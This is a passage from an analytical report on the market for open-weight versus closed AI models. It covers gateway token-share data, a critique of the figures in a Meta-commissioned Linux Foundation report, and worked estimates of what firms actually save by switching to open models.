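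OpenRouter's mix of customers is the bigger problem, and it may bias the open share in either direction. Its many startups probably push the share up. But Activant Capital, an investment firm, points out that OpenRouter doesn't host fine-tuned models, which make up 95% of the tokens at the inference provider Fireworks. Leaving them out may push the share down.

Activant estimates that OpenRouter processes 5% to 10% of the world's tokens, and also cites Fireworks' claim that it processes about nine times as many as OpenRouter. If both figures were right, Fireworks would process 45% to 90% of the world's tokens, which is hard to believe. OpenRouter's share is probably well below 5%.

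### New work or replaced work

Open models can gain token share even if firms are not leaving closed models. Vercel's reports for June and July give both the shares and the growth in total volume (59% in July), so we can calculate how the number of tokens changed. The table sets June's total at 100.

| Models | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models from the four labs | 29 | 57 | +97% |
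| Google | 24 | 17 | −29% |
| All others, mostly closed | 47 | 85 | +80% |
| Total | 100 | 159 | +59% |

Only Google's usage fell substantially. Its share of tokens for personal assistants fell by more than half in a month while DeepSeek's more than tripled, so some customers were almost certainly replacing a closed model with an open one. But Google's fall of 7 units could account for at most a quarter of the open models' gain of 28, and use of other closed models grew by 80%. By the same calculation, spending on Anthropic's models rose by about 46%. Vercel put Anthropic's share of all spending at 65%.

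In July, then, open models mostly took on additional work, and where they replaced closed models, they mainly replaced cheap ones. But there may have been more replacement than the totals show. One team may have moved an old job from Claude to DeepSeek while another started a new job on Claude. Closed labs may also have missed out on new work that they would have won if customers hadn't used open models.

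Ramp's records also suggest that firms were adding models. Of the firms that paid for multi-model platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The median firm in this group spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median firm that bought any AI, and 21% more than in May. But a firm that halved its use of Claude would still count as an Anthropic customer, so these figures are better evidence of whether firms drop a provider than of how much work they shift to other models.

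Much of the new work comes from agents, which generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, or 130.9 trillion a week, according to Menlo Ventures. That implies a weekly total of about 164 trillion, more than the gateway handled in all of 2025. If closed models still had the 31% share that Tunguz found, they would process about 50 trillion tokens a week, so their use would have grown greatly even as their share shrank. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a separate count, also found that use of both open and closed models rose between March and June, with open models growing faster.

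Replacement of closed models by open ones may have become more important after July. On Vercel, closed models' share of tokens fell from 64% to 44% in August. The number of closed tokens therefore fell unless the gateway's total volume grew by more than 45% that month. It could have, since volume had grown by 29% in June and 59% in July. If the closed share then fell below 30%, as heise online's figure implies, total volume would have had to grow by almost half again to keep closed use level.

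Customers on Vercel's gateway can change models quickly. Among teams with more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks by November. This is consistent with Menlo's finding that 11% of teams changed supplier in a year, because much of the movement is between models from the same company, and people who expect to switch are more likely to choose a gateway. Switching may have become harder elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that firms building agents were reluctant to change models because each step of a task depended on instructions they had tuned for the old one.

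## Linux Foundation reports and the savings that firms describe

Gateway records show how much customers spent on tokens, but not whether open models lowered a firm's overall costs. Most of the evidence on that comes from asking people at the firms. *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI* (Hermansen and Osborne, 2025) gathers many of their answers. The Linux Foundation's research arm published it in May 2025, and Meta, which makes the Llama models, commissioned it. The report mainly reviews existing studies and adds little new data, so the value of its figures depends on the original surveys.

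### Where the figures come from

Nagle and Meta publicised the report with a few numbers. Some are about open models, but others are about the software around them or AI of any kind.

| Figure | What it measures | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | AI-adopting organisations with some open source technology in their AI infrastructure | Software tools as well as models |
| 63% | Organisations using an open model | Open models |
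| Two thirds | Organisations that believe open source AI is cheaper to deploy | Open models |
| Over 50% | Respondents who saw any fall in a business unit's costs | AI in general |
| 3.5 times | Firms' software spending if open source did not exist | Open source software |

The 89% comes from the Linux Foundation's own survey on generative AI, but its meaning has changed as others have repeated it. Meta's *New research*, a paid message on the news site Axios, reports that nearly nine in ten adopters use "some form of open source technology" in their AI infrastructure. Nagle writes that 89% use open source AI somewhere in their infrastructure. TFiR's later *How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Economics, Talent, and Innovation* reports that 89% of adopters have an AI stack that "is open source". On Meta's wording, a firm that sends every request to GPT would count if it kept its documents in an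 open source database, so the figure doesn't show how many firms use open models.

The 63% figure is about AI models and comes from a survey of technology leaders and senior developers by the consulting firm McKinsey and two foundations. Nagle reports it as 63% of companies, but people in those jobs probably work for firms that use more AI than most.

The two-thirds figure reflects opinion, since Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) presents it as what organisations believe about the cost of deployment. Nagle credits it to the Linux Foundation report without naming the underlying survey. Nearly half of organisations gave cost savings as a major reason for choosing open source AI.

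The last of the AI figures is a mistake. Nagle cites studies as showing that AI can "cut business unit costs by over 50%". The figure comes from McKinsey's *The state of AI*, a survey of 1,491 people in July 2024. McKinsey asked respondents whose organisations used generative AI in a particular function, such as software engineering, whether it had changed that unit's costs. In six of the ten functions shown, more than half reported a decrease, from 51% in risk, legal and compliance to 61% in supply chain management. Nagle treats these percentages of respondents as the size of the saving. The survey could not have found a 50% cut, because the largest answer on offer was a decrease of 20% or more.

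The difference is large. If 61 of 100 equally large units cut their costs by 10% and the others saved nothing, the average saving would be 6.1%. That figure is probably nearer the truth, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* found that most firms reporting savings from AI put them below 10%. More than 80% of McKinsey's respondents saw no tangible effect on their whole organisation's earnings.

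### From AI's savings to open models' savings

Even a correct figure for the savings from AI would not show how much open models contribute. McKinsey's respondents could have been using any model, and the survey did not compare open models with closed ones. An open model's contribution is what a firm saves with it minus what the firm would have saved with the best closed alternative.

Suppose a customer service unit costs $10 million a year. A closed AI model reduces its staff costs by $1.1 million and costs $100,000, so the unit saves $1 million. If an open model did the same work for $10,000, the unit would save $1.09 million. About 8% of that, or $90,000, would come from choosing the open model, and the rest would come from using AI in general.

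Cheaper models could do more than save firms money if high prices are keeping some firms from using AI at all. An open model may then make some uses worthwhile that would be too expensive with a closed model, and the whole benefit of those uses would count as a gain from the open model. But some of these firms could probably use a cheap closed model instead.

Nagle also cites his estimate with Hoffmann and Zhou that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. That result does not carry over to AI models. Nagle and Yue found that without open models, total spending on OpenRouter would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5%. OpenRouter's records leave out models that firms run themselves, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

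Much of Nagle's remaining evidence also isn't specific to open-weight models. He reports that countries where people contribute more to open source see more startups, and that chip makers contributed more to PyTorch, a software library for building models, after Meta donated it to the Linux Foundation. Both findings are about software. His evidence on how AI changes work comes from GitHub's Copilot, a closed product. After GitHub introduced it, developers spent more time writing code and much less managing projects. Nagle also reports that 95% of hiring managers planned no AI-related job cuts and that AI skills may raise wages by over 20%, but these figures cover AI of every kind.

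Nagle acknowledges that more studies are needed, including a detailed comparison of what open and closed AI cost in different industries, regions and sizes of firm. A claim about savings from open models requires that comparison.

### What technology leaders told McKinsey

The 63% figure comes from the best survey in the Linux Foundation's review. McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation questioned more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* gives the main results, which describe the market around January 2025. More than half of respondents used open source in each of three areas: data, models and tools. In the technology industry, 72% of organisations used an open model. The most common open models came from Meta and Google.

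Sixty percent of respondents said open source AI was cheaper to implement than comparable proprietary tools, and 46% said it was cheaper to maintain. McKinsey did not publish the size of the savings. The lower figure for maintenance makes sense because a firm that avoids a supplier's fees may have to do more of the upkeep itself.

Proprietary tools did better on time to value, meaning how soon a system starts to produce benefits, with 48% of respondents calling them faster. A delay can offset the savings from a lower price for a long time. Suppose a system built on a closed model would be worth $50,000 a month to a firm, and an open model would save another $10,000 a month but take three months longer to set up. The firm would lose $150,000 during the delay and need 15 months of savings to recover it.

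Nagle describes open source AI as user-friendly, and McKinsey lists ease of use among the main reasons users were satisfied with their open models. But McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, an earlier preview of the same survey, reports that decision-makers more often found proprietary tools easier to use. These findings are compatible, because a firm may find its open model easy enough to use and still find a closed one easier. Only the direct comparison helps a buyer choose between open and closed models.

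Security was the main worry. Of the respondents, 56% named security and compliance as a barrier to using open source AI, and 45% named uncertainty about long-term support and updates. Among leaders who preferred proprietary tools, 72% gave security, risk and control as a top reason. In the full results, 62% were concerned about cybersecurity, 54% about regulatory compliance and 50% about infringing intellectual property.

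Seventy-six percent of respondents expected their organisations to use more open source AI over the next several years. By Menlo Ventures' figures, the open share of enterprise use fell during 2025 before recovering in 2026. The forecast may still have been right, since firms can use more open models while the open share shrinks if their use of closed models grows faster. Mozilla also has an interest in the subject. When it announced its 2026 report, it urged firms to be "owners, not renters" of their AI.

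### Meta's role and "open washing"

Critics have accused the Meta-commissioned report of "open washing", meaning calling a product open source when its terms do not justify the name. Meta's announcement calls Llama an open source model. Llama's weights are available to download, but Meta has not released the training data, and the licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

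Hermansen told TFiR that definitions of open source AI are still forming, and that the Linux Foundation, the Open Source Initiative and others are trying to align their frameworks. She was not replying to the critics. She describes the field fairly, but the report's sponsor benefits from a loose definition.

The label matters little to most buyers, because few of them have 700 million users. The loose use of "open source AI" weakens the economic argument more, because it allows people to count a database, a Llama model and the productivity gains from Copilot as evidence for the same thing. Meta's message on Axios, for example, goes directly from the nine-in-ten figure to Llama's 1.2 billion downloads.

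The Linux Foundation has a stake in the results. It appointed Nagle in the month the report came out. According to the Linux Foundation (2025), his role includes efforts to quantify how open source communities generate value.

Later reports in the series follow the same method. *The Value of Open Source AI for APEC Economies* (Hermansen and Sandberg, 2025) reviewed existing evidence on countries around the Pacific. Its largest estimate is a productivity gain of up to $3.8 trillion through 2038 from AI adoption as a whole. *The Value of Open Source AI for the Canadian Economy* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026) cites forecasts that AI will add $180 billion a year by 2030 and up to 9% to Canada's GDP by 2035. These forecasts also cover AI as a whole, so none of the three figures shows how much open models would add.

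A February 2026 report on India, which the Linux Foundation produced with Meta, is more relevant. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), 76% of Indian startups use open source AI. That figure doesn't measure how much the startups use open models or what they save. The report also claims that India has the world's highest yearly AI hiring rate, but this concerns AI in general.

### What companies say about switching

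By 2026, some large companies were describing their moves to open models. The telecoms company AT&T reportedly runs about 40% of its AI workload on them and aims for 70%. The dating app Tinder reportedly moved some of its requests to open models after its projected yearly bill rose from $1 million to $10 million. Mozilla also names Microsoft and Uber as companies rethinking their reliance on closed tools as costs rise.

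These accounts are more concrete than survey answers, but they do not show how much anyone saved. If AT&T measures its workload in tokens, and tokens from open models cost it a tenth as much as the closed-model tokens they replaced, moving 40% of the work to open models would cut the bill by 36%, and moving 70% would cut it by 63%. If AT&T counts applications instead, the saving cannot be calculated this way. Firms also tend to move their simplest tasks first. A cheap closed model could often do those tasks too, so the saving due specifically to open models would be smaller.

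Tinder's $10 million bill was a projection, and the company moved only some of its requests. If those requests made up half of the projected bill and the new models cost a tenth as much, Tinder would save $4.5 million and still pay $5.5 million, more than five times the original bill. If the requests made up a tenth of the projected bill, it would save $900,000.

Companies whose switch went well also have more reason to talk about it than companies that gave up. The consulting firm PwC, which sees many clients, said it did not yet see open models in use at scale. That is an impression rather than a count, but it fits Mozilla's survey of 1,494 developers from May 2026. According to Carey's (2026) summary in *Mozilla Report*, enterprises were still struggling to get open models into production, so AT&T and Tinder may be ahead of most firms.

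### Costs beyond the price of tokens

Accounts of switching usually compare token prices. A firm that rents an open model from an inference provider also has to pay people to adapt its software, test the results and review security. Much of this work costs about the same however many tokens the firm uses, so the gain depends on volume:

net yearly saving = tokens × (closed price − open price) − extra yearly costs

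Nagle and Yue's main example uses prices of $2.00 per million tokens for GPT-4.1 and $0.18 for Qwen. At those prices, a firm using 10 billion tokens a month would save $218,400 a year on tokens by using Qwen instead of GPT-4.1. Hiring one more engineer at $200,000 a year would cancel nearly all of that saving, but only 9% of the saving at ten times the volume. If the extra costs came to $500,000 a year, the firm would need to use about 23 billion tokens a month to break even.

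Firms that run a model on their own hardware also pay nearly as much for an idle chip as for a busy one. Suppose a server rents for $14,600 a month and can process 20 billion tokens a month. At full use, it costs $0.73 per million tokens. If the firm has work for only a tenth of that capacity, the cost is $7.30 per million, several times what OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1. An inference provider can combine many customers' requests to keep its machines busy, which is one reason paying a provider is often cheaper than running the model in-house.

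Testing is a recurring cost. New models replace old ones within weeks on some gateways, and the same open model can perform differently from one provider to the next, so a firm may need to check both the model and the provider. Firms that use closed models also have to test new versions, and their security teams have to approve suppliers, so only the extra work that an open model causes should count against it. That extra work may be small for a firm with an experienced AI team.

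The last drawback is dependence on Chinese developers, who make many of the most popular open models. A firm that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, or rents them from an American provider, does not have to send data to China, and DeepSeek cannot take back a model the firm has already downloaded. But the firm depends on DeepSeek for the next version. If DeepSeek keeps that version closed, or if a regulator or an important customer objects to Chinese models, the firm must pay to switch again.
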